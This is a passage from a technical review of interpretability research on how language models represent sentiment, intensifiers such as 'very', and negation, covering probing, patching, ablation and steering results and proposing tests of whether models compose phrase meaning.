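"Very" would change the model's predictions sensibly even though it has no effect along d, where its slope is 1 and its offset is 0. After "very good", the scores for "loved" and "hated" are both 1 higher than after "good". Because "loved" is already far ahead of "hated", the main effect is to make "loved" more likely and neutral words less likely. After "very bad", the same happens with "hated".

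The logit difference between "loved" and "hated", the usual measure in sentiment experiments, would miss the difference in intensity because it is +4 for both positive phrases and −4 for both negative ones. A later layer would have to multiply polarity and intensity, or do something equivalent, to combine them into one signed score, and next-word prediction may never require this.

### What an adverb adds to an adjective

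Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, came closer to a test of composition by comparing the same adjective with and without an adverb. They studied 24 adverbs in three groups of eight:

- degree, from "hardly" and "slightly" through "very" to "completely"
- modality, which expresses how likely something is, from "maybe" to "definitely"
- frequency, from "never" to "always"

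For each adverb they took the activation at the adjective in a phrase such as "very good", subtracted the activation of plain "good", and compared the difference with a vector from the bottom of the adverb's scale to the top:

cos[h(adverb + adjective) − h(adjective), h(top) − h(bottom)]

They averaged this over the same 40 common adjectives for every adverb and ranked the adverbs by the result. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order and the rank correlation within each group, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

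| Model | Pairs in order | Modality | Frequency | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 64% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa | 53% | 0.77 | −0.32 | 0.64 |

None of the degree correlations is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.74 when a group has only eight adverbs. Lorge and Pierrehumbert also tried the two methods that Garí Soler and Apidianaki had used for adjectives, but the best result for degree in any of the three models was 0.68. These correlations may underestimate how well the models represent the adverbs, because the correct order is debatable. For example, Lorge and Pierrehumbert ranked "really" above "very", while SO-CAL ranks "very" higher.

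Even a perfect ranking would not have shown that "very" strengthens the adjective. The difference for any adjective x can be split into a part n that is the same for every adjective and a part r(x) that depends on the adjective:

h(very x) − h(x) = n + r(x)

On the lexical account, r(x) has no component along the sentiment direction. Averaging over 40 adjectives mostly keeps n and loses r(x), the part that could make "good" more positive and "bad" more negative. The list included both words, but also "federal", "military" and "young", which have little sentiment for "very" to strengthen. Projecting the same differences onto a sentiment direction and sorting them by the adjective's polarity would have given a slope.

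Lorge and Pierrehumbert also tested the models' predictions by hiding the adverb in 960 passages from political discussions on Reddit and checking how highly each model ranked the original adverb among its guesses. One passage, for example, said that slavery was not moral but was "certainly" legal. A score of 1 would mean that the original adverb always ranked first. RoBERTa scored 0.28 for adverbs of degree, 0.18 for modality and 0.21 for frequency. People would probably score low too, since many adverbs fit most of these gaps.

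More tellingly, the models often ranked "not" above the original adverb, even though "not" would usually contradict what the writer meant. RoBERTa ranked the original adverb above "not" in 67% of the degree examples, 57% of the modality examples and 52% of the frequency examples. The average over the three groups was 41% for BERT-large and 11% for GPT-2. GPT-2 was at a disadvantage because it processes text from left to right and couldn't use the adjective after the gap. The predictions of BERT and RoBERTa were heavily skewed towards common words, and "not" and "very" appeared whatever the original adverb was.

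The entailment test used 40,960 sentences, some with invented adjectives, that each had a logically correct answer. For example, in "If it is often special, then it is at least ___ special", "sometimes" fits and "always" does not. Over all three groups of adverbs, BERT-large was right 35% of the time and RoBERTa 42%. Most of the errors were "not" or another negative word, which is always wrong in this test. When the researchers skipped those words and took the next suitable guess, both models reached 88%.

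That 88% probably overstates the models' ability. Some templates required a stronger adverb, and frequent words like "very" and "always" usually meet that requirement. In the others, "at least" hints that the answer isn't at the top of the scale. The models also often repeated the adverb already in the sentence, and Lorge and Pierrehumbert left these repetitions out of the accuracy figures. However, the models did slightly better with rare and invented adjectives than with common ones, so they weren't relying on memorized phrases. They seem to have learned something about how the adverbs themselves rank in strength. The entailment test can't show whether "very" changes how they represent "good".

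### Degree in newer models

The most detailed recent test of degree adverbs measures a model's actions. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation" and recorded the share of time it allocated. Tabach tested ten modifiers in place of [word], from "slightly" to "drastically", 30 times each.

With random sampling turned off, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" gave a median of 45%, lower than "slightly", while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. The outputs followed the expected order fairly well overall (a rank correlation of 0.845), but the ten words produced only five different medians.

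The current share stated in the prompt affected the allocation even more than the word did. When that share was 0% or 5%, strong words led to allocations about 40 points higher than weak ones. When it was 75%, all ten words led to an allocation of 80%. Tabach attributes this to the shrinking room for an increase, which resembles the cap on human best-worst ratings. The results show that Haiku distinguishes strong modifiers from weak ones, but a preference for round numbers could hide finer distinctions inside the model. Also, none of the instructions expressed a sentiment that the adverb could strengthen.

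Research on emotion vectors examines models' internal representations. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) analyzed Claude Sonnet 4.5, deriving the vector for each emotion from stories that never name it, and van der Ben and colleagues followed their analysis. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the main axes of variation among these vectors approximate valence and arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is).

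The intensity direction above is different from an arousal axis separate from valence, though the two may look alike. "Very calm" is more intense than "calm" but lower in arousal. An adverb that strengthens whatever it modifies would therefore have to move different emotions in opposite directions along the arousal axis, as it does along the sentiment axis.

Sofroniew and colleagues also varied degree directly by changing quantities. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) describes these tests as scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant. Barenholtz considers them, along with the steering experiments, the most likely place to find evidence about the model itself. The reason comes from repeating the story test with static word vectors, averaging the vectors of all the words in a story and ignoring their order. The original stories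 are not public, so Barenholtz used stories from a replication with twelve emotions. On new topics, this method picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess.

A lexical method can therefore recognize much of the emotion in a story that never names it. It can even pass a test that seems to require processing negation. Other researchers had found a "pain axis" in 25 open models and checked it on descriptions of injuries that cause no pain. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors also place painless injuries well below painful ones, at −0.07 to −0.67 compared with about +0.7. The two kinds of sentence evidently differ in enough other words for the averaged vectors to separate them.

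Changing only a number removes most of those clues, so a response to the change is better evidence that the model combines the number with its surroundings. The test still needs a control, like "bad" beside "good". If a model's representation of alarm increased with any larger number, the model would pass a test about hours of pain, but the representation would also increase with hours of sleep. A changed number also makes the situation itself more or less severe, whereas "very" changes the strength of a description, so a model could handle one and not the other.

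Other recent work on emotion directions doesn't test degree. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and used tweets' scores along them to classify the tweets as positive or negative. The classifiers were 88.66% and 90.70% accurate. "Good" and "very good" would both be labelled positive, so accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model distinguishes them.

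### How to measure the slope of "very"

The nearest thing to a measured effect of an intensifier on sentiment inside a network is still the result for "extremely" in the recurrent classifier trained on Yelp reviews. For a language model, the four-sentence design for negation needs only one change:

k = [s(very good) − s(very bad)] / [s(also good) − s(also bad)]

A hedge such as "somewhat" can replace "very". The researcher should also record how far each phrase moves along an intensity direction, built from equal numbers of positive and negative word pairs so that sentiment cancels. If k is 1 and "very" moves both "good" and "bad" up the intensity direction, the model represents degree separately from sentiment. If k is 1 and neither phrase moves along either direction, the model may not represent the effect of "very" at that position, or it may represent it along a direction that nobody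 has looked for.

The experiment needs more adjective pairs than the one for "not", because degree adverbs have a much smaller effect. If k varies as much across pairs as assumed for "not", thirty pairs would be barely enough to distinguish SO-CAL's value of 1.25 for "very" from 1. About a hundred pairs would reduce the margin of error to 0.1.

Intensifiers that carry sentiment of their own allow a sharper test. "Terribly" comes from a negative word but strengthens "good" in "terribly good", and "pretty" is positive as an adjective but doesn't make "pretty awful" less negative. If a model adds a fixed score for each word, "terribly good" should score below "good". If it composes the words, "terribly good" should score above "good" and "terribly bad" below "bad". As with "not", the test should include combinations too rare to memorize, such as "terribly scenic".

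## Changing the sentiment direction and watching the output

Interventions, unlike probes, can show that a model uses the information in its activations. Language models clearly use the sentiment direction by this test. Tigges and colleagues reversed more than half of one model's predictions about film-review phrases by swapping that direction alone. But the experiment is much less informative about how models represent the sentiment of phrases than of words, because the polarity of most reviews is obvious from individual words.

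### Swapping the direction between reviews

Tigges and colleagues ran the swap on Pythia-1.4b with phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They put each phrase into a prompt ending in "Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". They dropped the 17% of examples that the model got wrong, then paired positive phrases with negative ones of the same token length, which gave 460 pairs. Within each pair, they exchanged the sentiment activations using directional patching in a single layer. They had fitted the direction only to single adjectives in their movie template.

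The table gives the share of predictions that the swap reversed, using the best layer for each method.

| Direction | Movie template | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage because it searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and push activations outside their normal range. Overfitting to the template would lower the Treebank figure, so it can't explain the 53.5%, but activations outside the normal range might contribute to it.

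The k-means figure matters for the negation readings in GPT-2 small because the example with "fail", "doubt" and "like" used a k-means direction. In Pythia-1.4b, a k-means direction reversed only about one Treebank prediction in seven. It moved the logit difference 22.1% of the way to a full reversal, compared with 47.0% for DAS, so it has an effect, but one that is often too small to change the answer. The best evidence that the direction responds to negation and the best evidence that models use it come from different models and fitting methods.

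The Treebank figure fell to 49.0% when DAS could use two dimensions and to 39.4% when it could use three. This is some evidence for a single sentiment axis, but it doesn't rule out another axis for composed sentiment. The template has no modifiers, so nothing in it would have led DAS to such an axis.

### Removing the direction, and what to compare it with

The ablation described earlier used the DAS direction. It cut Pythia-2.8b's accuracy on Treebank sentences to 62% and reduced the logit difference by 71%, while ablating random directions barely changed either figure. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, ablating the DAS direction cut accuracy from 100% to 57%.

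Both samples contain only reviews that the model classified correctly. For the Treebank, Tigges and colleagues also required a sentiment label to be among the model's ten most likely next tokens. This filtering is reasonable, since a prediction that is already wrong can't show a loss of accuracy. However, it probably removes sentences with difficult negations more often than those with simple ones, and they don't report how many negated sentences remained.

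Radwan found a similar effect with the valence axis built from emotional paragraphs. Removing it lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points across three models, while removing random directions of equal size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The paragraphs contain far more context than single adjectives, but overall accuracy still combines results on sentences that need composition with results on sentences that don't.

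Random directions can also be too easy a comparison. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually contains a tiny share of the activation, so removing it changes very little. Khan and colleagues removed the space spanned by their eight emotion directions from one layer near the middle of each Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the 0.5B model and 9.67 in the 3B model. Removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But the emotion space accounted for 4.66% and 8.10% of the activations' energy (their squared length), and the random spaces for 0.77% and 0.35%.

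Khan and colleagues then scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet until it changed the activations as much as the random removal did. It still reduced performance by 2.39 points more than the random removal in the 0.5B model and 1.10 points more in the 3B model. Both differences were significant after one correction for multiple comparisons, but under a second method the 3B interval included zero. On SST-2 film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction. They call these analyses exploratory, partly because they had already looked at the tweets.

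The losses are small partly because the matched test removes little of the emotion component. Energy grows with the square of the amount removed, so the average figures imply that the test removed roughly 41% of the component in the 0.5B model (√(0.77/4.66)) and 21% in the 3B model. The result is good evidence that these directions matter more than random ones, but a poor measure of how much the models rely on them.

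The result also isn't evidence that the directions represent the sentiment of phrases rather than individual words. Khan and colleagues built the directions by averaging activations over all the tokens of a text, and such an average can reflect mostly the individual words. If film reviews depend more than tweets on how words combine, a direction that represents individual words would have less effect on the reviews, which is what happened. But the two samples differ in too many other ways to conclude that the directions represent mostly individual words.

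### A running total would pass the same tests

Ablating a simple tally of word scores would also lower accuracy, and swapping the tallies of two reviews would reverse most predictions. The lexical and compositional accounts predict different results only when a phrase has the opposite sentiment to its individual words, which is fairly rare in reviews.

A bag-of-words classifier gets about 90% of IMDB reviews right, so removing a purely lexical direction from a model that relied on it could easily cut accuracy to 57%. The large drop is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction is purely lexical.

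The 46.5% of Treebank predictions that didn't reverse don't show that the model stores composed sentiment elsewhere, either, because the swap changed only one layer and the sentiment words in two phrases of the same length often sit at different positions. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that they missed some of the relevant components and that later layers may partly undo the change.

### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

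The comma results are more promising as evidence of composition, because the vector at the comma in "I did not like it, but" can contain information from the whole preceding clause, including both "not" and "like".

Ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone left Pythia-2.8b with 82% accuracy, and replacing the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector left it with 81%. Nearly everything that commas contribute to classification therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction. If the model stored composed sentiment at commas in some other direction, replacing the whole vector should have reduced accuracy more. But this argument is weak for negation, because a handful of negated sentences would barely affect average accuracy.

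Tigges and colleagues examined punctuation more closely with short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model must predict whether a named character feels excited or nervous. The researchers swapped "loves" and "hates", then patched the value vectors, which attention copies from one position to another. They kept the attention pattern fixed so each position had the same weight as before.

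In Pythia-2.8b, patching only the words before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and patching everything reduced it by 75%. Punctuation mattered in all seven models they tested, but its share varied widely:

| Model | Words before commas | Commas and full stops | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% |
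| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation became more important with distance. With no added text, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. When the researchers inserted irrelevant text after each statement about parties, this ratio rose, reaching 1.15 with 22 added tokens.

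Names and other nouns can also hold sentiment information, as the comma does. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) carry information from the comma to the repeat of the character's name near the end, and other heads carry it from there to the last token. In GPT-2 small, on the original movie template, heads gather sentiment at the final "movie" in "This movie is". Patching the nine heads involved at the adjective and verb reversed 58.3% of predictions when limited to the sentiment direction, and 97% when it covered all directions. So even with plain adjectives, these heads use some information outside the sentiment direction.

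The party stories rule out a lexical model that only adds up word scores across the whole text. A story in which Jack loves parties and Carl hates them contains the same words as one with the names exchanged, so the total couldn't show which of them is excited. The language model must attach sentiment to the right clause or person. But "loves" could still contribute a fixed score within its own clause, since none of these clauses contains a negator. Tigges and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with clauses such as "Jack doesn't hate parties", and there seems to be no published version that includes them.

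### Testing negated and plain phrases separately

An intervention at the adjective can measure the modifier slope directly. Suppose that the model's logit difference L rises with the sentiment of the phrase, L = g·s(phrase) + constant, and that "not" follows the usual line, s(not x) = c + k·s(x). Adding a small amount δ to the sentiment activation at the adjective, before the model combines it with "not", then changes the output by

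g·δ for "also bad"

g·k·δ for "not bad"

and the ratio of the two changes is k. If k is −0.4, making "bad" one unit more positive lowers the output for "not bad" by 0.4g. That makes sense, because the milder the criticism, the less praise there is in denying it.

Once the model has combined the two words, the added amount goes directly into the phrase's score and the ratio becomes 1. On the lexical account, the ratio is 1 in every layer. A negative ratio in early layers that rises to 1 later would be strong evidence of composition and would show roughly where it happens. A ratio of 1 throughout is harder to interpret, because the model could also judge "not bad" without using the adjective's score on this direction. The researcher would need to check whether the model judges "not bad" correctly.

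In the second test, the researcher patches the comma's activation from "The film was not bad," into "The film was also bad," while keeping the attention pattern and the earlier words' value vectors fixed, as in the party stories. Comparing the effect of patching only the sentiment direction with that of patching the whole vector separates three possibilities.

| What the comma contains | Effect of patching the sentiment direction | Effect of patching the whole vector |
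|---|---|---|
| A total of word scores | More negative | More negative |
| Composed sentiment on the direction | More positive | More positive |
| Composed sentiment elsewhere | No rise | More positive |

A total of word scores makes the output more negative because it counts "not" against the film as well as "bad".

Ablation could also help, if researchers reported results for "not bad" separately. If the direction encodes only the sentiment of individual words and the model gets the phrase right by another route, ablation removes a misleading negative score and should make the answer more positive. If the direction encodes the sentiment of the whole phrase, ablation should make the answer less positive. An overall accuracy figure averages these opposite effects. Researchers should also report how many negated phrases the model got right before they filtered out its failures, since the remaining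 phrases may not be typical.

For negation in general, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) already steers with directions taken at the same two positions, the negated word and the sentence's final token.

### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that models process negative valence in earlier layers than positive. The experiment used three small Llama and Qwen chat models and 100 sets of three prompts. In each set, one prompt gave good news (such as acceptance to a PhD programme), one gave bad news (such as rejection), and one described the situation neutrally. Venkatesh patched activations from the good or bad news into the neutral prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model favoured replies like "congratulations" over replies like "sorry" and "noted". The effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through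 the models' layers, and the effect of bad news peaked at 14% to 27%.

Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" and "failed" may be easy to recognize without much context. Under this explanation, the early layers respond to negative words, and the sentiment of the situation emerges in later layers.

The depth of the bad-news peak may depend on how Venkatesh defined it. The peak is the layer with the "maximum patch effect", and it is unclear whether the sign of the effect counts. If patching bad news changes the score by 0 in layer 2 and by −4 in layer 20, the signed maximum is at layer 2. Larger peak effects went with more negative responses to bad news, which is easier to explain if Venkatesh ignored the sign. The steering results are another reason for caution. The good-news direction moved 92% to 100% of neutral prompts the right way, but the bad-news direction had the reverse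 of its intended effect in Llama and only a weak effect in the Qwen models.

Some of the prompts would be useful for testing phrases. One says a contract "was not renewed", and another says a biopsy "came back positive", which is bad news despite the word "positive". Venkatesh did not analyse these prompts separately, and both contain other clues, such as "let go" and "further treatment". Patching from "I was not rejected" would be a cleaner test. If the early layers respond only to the word "rejected", this prompt should still have a negative effect there.

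### Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) studied how models reverse the sentiment of a text when asked to, in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* They gave GPT-2 a prompt that labels "This movie is good" as positive and then asks for a negative version beginning "This movie is". They measured how much each part of the model pushed the output towards the desired word, "bad", rather than "good". One attention head in layer 7 carries information from the new label to the end of the prompt, which helps the model make the change. Two heads in layer 10 carry over the original word, which makes the change harder.

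In a second version, the prompt ends in "This movie is not", so the desired word changes from "bad" to "good". The contributions of most of the important heads changed sign. This doesn't show that the heads responded to "not", because a head that ignored it would produce the same result. If a head always favours "good" over "bad" by 1, its contribution is −1 when the desired word is "bad" and +1 when it is "good".

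The MLPs are the parts of each layer that process every position separately. In layers 8 and 9, they favoured the desired word in both versions, "bad" without "not" and "good" with it. This suggests that GPT-2 combines "not" with the sentiment it has to express. But the measurement concerns the choice of the next word, so it doesn't show that the combined result lies on the sentiment direction.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified the information that the layer 7 head carries from the label and asked GPT-2 to rewrite Treebank sentences. The share of rewrites with reversed sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. A model can reverse a sentence's sentiment either by inserting "not" or by replacing "good" with "bad", and the share of reversed sentences doesn't distinguish the two.

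### Steering with hidden valence

Steering also works on the sentiment direction. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues subtracted larger and larger multiples of it from the first layer, and the model's continuations of a positive film review became steadily more negative.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the choice of vector. Khan and colleagues steered the 3B Qwen model on film reviews with a valence direction built from their emotion directions. At their highest strength, this direction moved the sentiment score by 0.34, less than the most effective of 50 random directions (0.47). After they removed patterns common to neutral text from the direction, it moved the score by 1.21. A direction fitted to sentiment labels moved the score by 2.33. A negation test that used the uncorrected direction might mostly measure the patterns shared with neutral text.

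In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven open models with a vector built from passages about states such as contentment and dread. Each model processed text about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers added the vector only during the text about one place, then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so any difference in the model's choice had to come from stored activations, which the model accessed through attention when processing later tokens.

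Steering a zone more positively made five of the seven models favour it. When Berg and Kaiser combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. In the five models with a clear effect, it also outperformed vectors for contrasts unrelated to valence, such as indoor and outdoor. The effect remained when the text contained only the zone's name and an empty reply. Models can therefore use valence stored at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, which they would need to do if commas stored the sentiment of a clause. But the researchers added the valence themselves, so the result doesn't show what a model would store at those positions after reading "not bad".

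In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was almost absent before the model was trained on human or simulated preferences. GPT-2 and Pythia have had no such training, so the way they respond to an intervention may not predict how chat models respond.

The question about which zone to avoid is the part of the experiment most relevant to negation. In every model where steering affected the answer to the original question, this question reversed the effect, so positive steering made the model less likely to name the steered zone. The stored valence was the same, but a later word reversed its effect on the answer. A model could handle some negations the same way, with a sentiment direction that stays lexical. For "not" itself, *How Language Models Process Negation* reports a different mechanism, in which the model builds a representation of the negated phrase and moves it to the last token while suppressing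 the representation of the plain phrase.

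## How language models combine "not" with the word it negates

In a transformer, only attention can pass information from "not" to "good". *How Language Models Process Negation* traces how this happens in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The prompts are about facts and categories, not sentiment, but the results suggest where a model might combine the words of a negated phrase and why its answer might not reflect the combined meaning.

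### The route from "not" to the answer

The researchers wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, giving 648 prompts. Each prompt has a matching version without negation, for example with "indeed" in place of "not".

In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell negated prompts from plain ones using the activations at the last token of the negated phrase ("amphibian" in the example). The classifier was almost perfect by layer 4. This shows that information about "not" has reached "amphibian" by then, but not that the model has combined the two.

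Attention in the middle layers then carries information about the whole phrase to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. To find these layers, the researchers restricted the last token's attention, a few layers at a time, to itself and the first token of the prompt. The models already give these two positions 64% to 80% of the last token's attention, so the change is milder than it sounds. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14. These attention outputs promote words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gases", "inland" for "not located near the ocean" and "America" for "not in Asia".

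Finally, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 promote specific answers. The researchers split the MLP outputs into features with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence for this step is thin, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found such interpretable features for only eight.

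### Construction and suppression

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. In the first, construction, it builds a representation of the negated phrase, which promotes matching answers. In the second, suppression, it promotes animals in general and suppresses amphibians.

To look for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers listed the ten tokens that the attention output promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. They then used another language model to check whether any of these tokens related to the negated phrase. At least one did in over 80% of the prompts. The tokens that attention pushed down most included words related to the original concept in over 30% of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers concluded that the model uses both mechanisms, but that construction is more important.

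The gap between 80% and 30% is a poor measure of the mechanisms' relative strength. Each prompt offered up to 90 promoted tokens, and the paper gives no comparable count for plain prompts, so the rate of accidental matches is unknown. "Not an amphibian" is also much easier to match than "amphibian", since almost any other animal counts. And the percentages measure how often a mechanism appears, not how much it changes the answer.

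For sentiment, the two mechanisms predict different modifier slopes. As a rough model, suppose that suppression removes a fraction σ of the word's score and construction adds the opposite sentiment with strength γ:

s(not x) = (1 − σ)·s(x) − γ·s(x)

The slope is then k = 1 − σ − γ. Suppression alone can lower k only to 0, because removing all the sentiment of "good" leaves nothing. A negative slope, like the rough human value of −0.4, requires construction. To reach −0.4, γ would have to be 0.4 with full suppression and 0.9 with half suppression. A model that only suppressed would produce results like the brain recordings, in which negation weakened the adjective without reversing it.

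Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give suppression a larger role in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. Under negation, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", and other heads attend more to "the capital of", so the answer is still a city. MLP neurons then promote an alternative such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote similar candidates whichever answer the model has to exclude.

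The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. "Amphibian" is in the prompt, so attention can combine it with "not" directly, whereas the model has to retrieve "Madrid" from memory. "Not good" is more like the amphibian case because "good" is also in the prompt. But if "not" promoted the same word, "bad", after every evaluative word, the model would get "not good" right and "not bad" wrong, as it would if "not" had a fixed negative score.

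### Sensitivity without accuracy

*How Language Models Process Negation* also measures how well six models of about 7 billion parameters handle the prompts. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, such as "dog" over "frog" for "not an amphibian". Sensitivity is the share of pairs of plain and negated prompts in which negation moves the logit difference towards the right answer, even if the wrong one stays ahead. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 in the plain prompt and by 1 in the negated one, the model counts as sensitive to the negation but still gets the negated prompt wrong.

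| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

All six models respond to almost every "not", yet their accuracy on negated prompts is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging over several right and wrong answers per prompt raises it only to between 53% and 64%.

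The researchers blame shortcut attention, in which heads in later layers promote words associated with the prompt regardless of the negation. For example, a model completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird" because "fly" is associated with "bird". For the last column of the table, they switched off the last token's attention to the rest of the prompt from some layer onwards. The best starting layer was between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through the model. They chose it using the same prompts they report results on, so some of the gain is probably due to selection, and even then about a third of the answers were wrong. The size of the gain still suggests that the models had a usable representation of the negated phrase.

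Sensitivity alone would be weaker evidence, because a model in which "not" only halved every preference would score 100%. "Indeed" may also strengthen the plain answer, which would make the negated prompt look more different than it is.

The same thing could happen with sentiment. Suppose the final logit difference between "positive" and "negative" has two parts: an association with the adjective itself, with weight a, and the sentiment of the phrase, with weight b. If the phrase has slope k and no offset, the output has the slope

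k(output) = (a + b·k) / (a + b)

With equal weights and k = −0.4, the output slope is 0.3. If "good" and "bad" have scores of +2 and −2, the output is 4 for "good", 1.2 for "not good", −1.2 for "not bad" and −4 for "bad". The model reverses the sentiment of "bad" internally when "not" precedes it, but its output for "not bad" is still negative.

A model's sentiment output can therefore look lexical even if its middle layers have a compositional sentiment direction. The reading at the last layer could look lexical for the same reason. Repeating the classification with late attention switched off would test this. If the output slope then turned negative, the lexical answers would be coming from the late layers.

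Newer models have the same weakness on factual questions. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated versions of questions from six benchmarks, some of them about images. Models that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Gemma's negation mechanism was still active when the model failed, but weaker. One head in layer 31 cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the changes that negation made to the selected neurons lowered the repetition rate on failed examples from 100% to 58.6%.

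If "not" has a similarly limited effect on sentiment, it should fail most often on strong words. For example, "not good" might come out negative while "not terrific" stayed positive. The shifting rule predicts the same ordering, but this result wouldn't necessarily mean that the model follows that rule, because a correction too weak to overcome a strong association could also produce it.

### Negation heads in GPT-2

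GPT-2 small is the model in which Tigges and colleagues saw sentiment activations change sign at negated words, so it would help to know which of its heads process negation. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, searched for them with 12,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences in eight templates, such as capital cities, jobs and abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump"). For each pair, they compared the probability of the same next word t:

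score = log P(t | plain) − log P(t | negated)

They then copied activations from the plain sentence into the negated one. The score changed most when they did this in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12, especially for two attention heads, L5H11 and L4H4. They ranked the heads on 938 pairs about abilities and tested the top ones on 402 others. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation, including "never" and "can't", while zeroing random heads had little effect. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction (from 0.762 to 0.755).

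Al Mofael and colleagues' interpretation is less convincing than their finding about location. They count a positive score as a failure, but a positive score means that "not" made the word less likely, which is often correct. For example, "France" should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". The capital-city sentences had an average score of 2.04, so "not" typically made the word about 7.7 times less likely, yet the researchers give these sentences a failure rate of 100%.

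On the opposite reading, zeroing the heads made GPT-2 respond more strongly to negation, so the heads would normally weaken that response, as shortcut attention does. The patching results are also puzzling. Copying the whole final activation from the plain sentence would make the two probabilities equal and bring the score to zero, but copying only these heads' outputs moved the average score further from zero. The heads clearly affect what GPT-2 predicts after "not", but it isn't clear what they contribute.

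The readings for "fail", "doubt" and "like" changed sign at roughly these layers, so the heads are worth testing for an effect on sentiment. Al Mofael and colleagues did not measure what the heads add along the sentiment direction. One of their templates uses the verb "likes", but they scored it using the probability of the next word.

### Adding and removing "not" with a vector

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* takes a different approach and controls negation with a single steering vector. The researchers generated pairs of short sentences that differ only in a negator, 350 in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They used 150 pairs per language to compute the average difference:

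d = average of [h(negated) − h(plain)]

They then asked six instruction-trained models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to translate other sentences. As each model ran, they added or subtracted a multiple of d at every token of the source sentence in one layer. They counted the change as a success only if it reversed the translation's polarity, kept the content and target language, and did not produce repetitive or broken text.

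| Test | Adding negation | Removing negation |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences, six models | 86.9–99.0% | 77.0–95.0% |
| All four languages, six models | 60.0–99.0% | 74.5–100% |
| Longer natural sentences, English vector, three models | 58.4–95.4% | 65.0–99.5% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0% | 0–8% |

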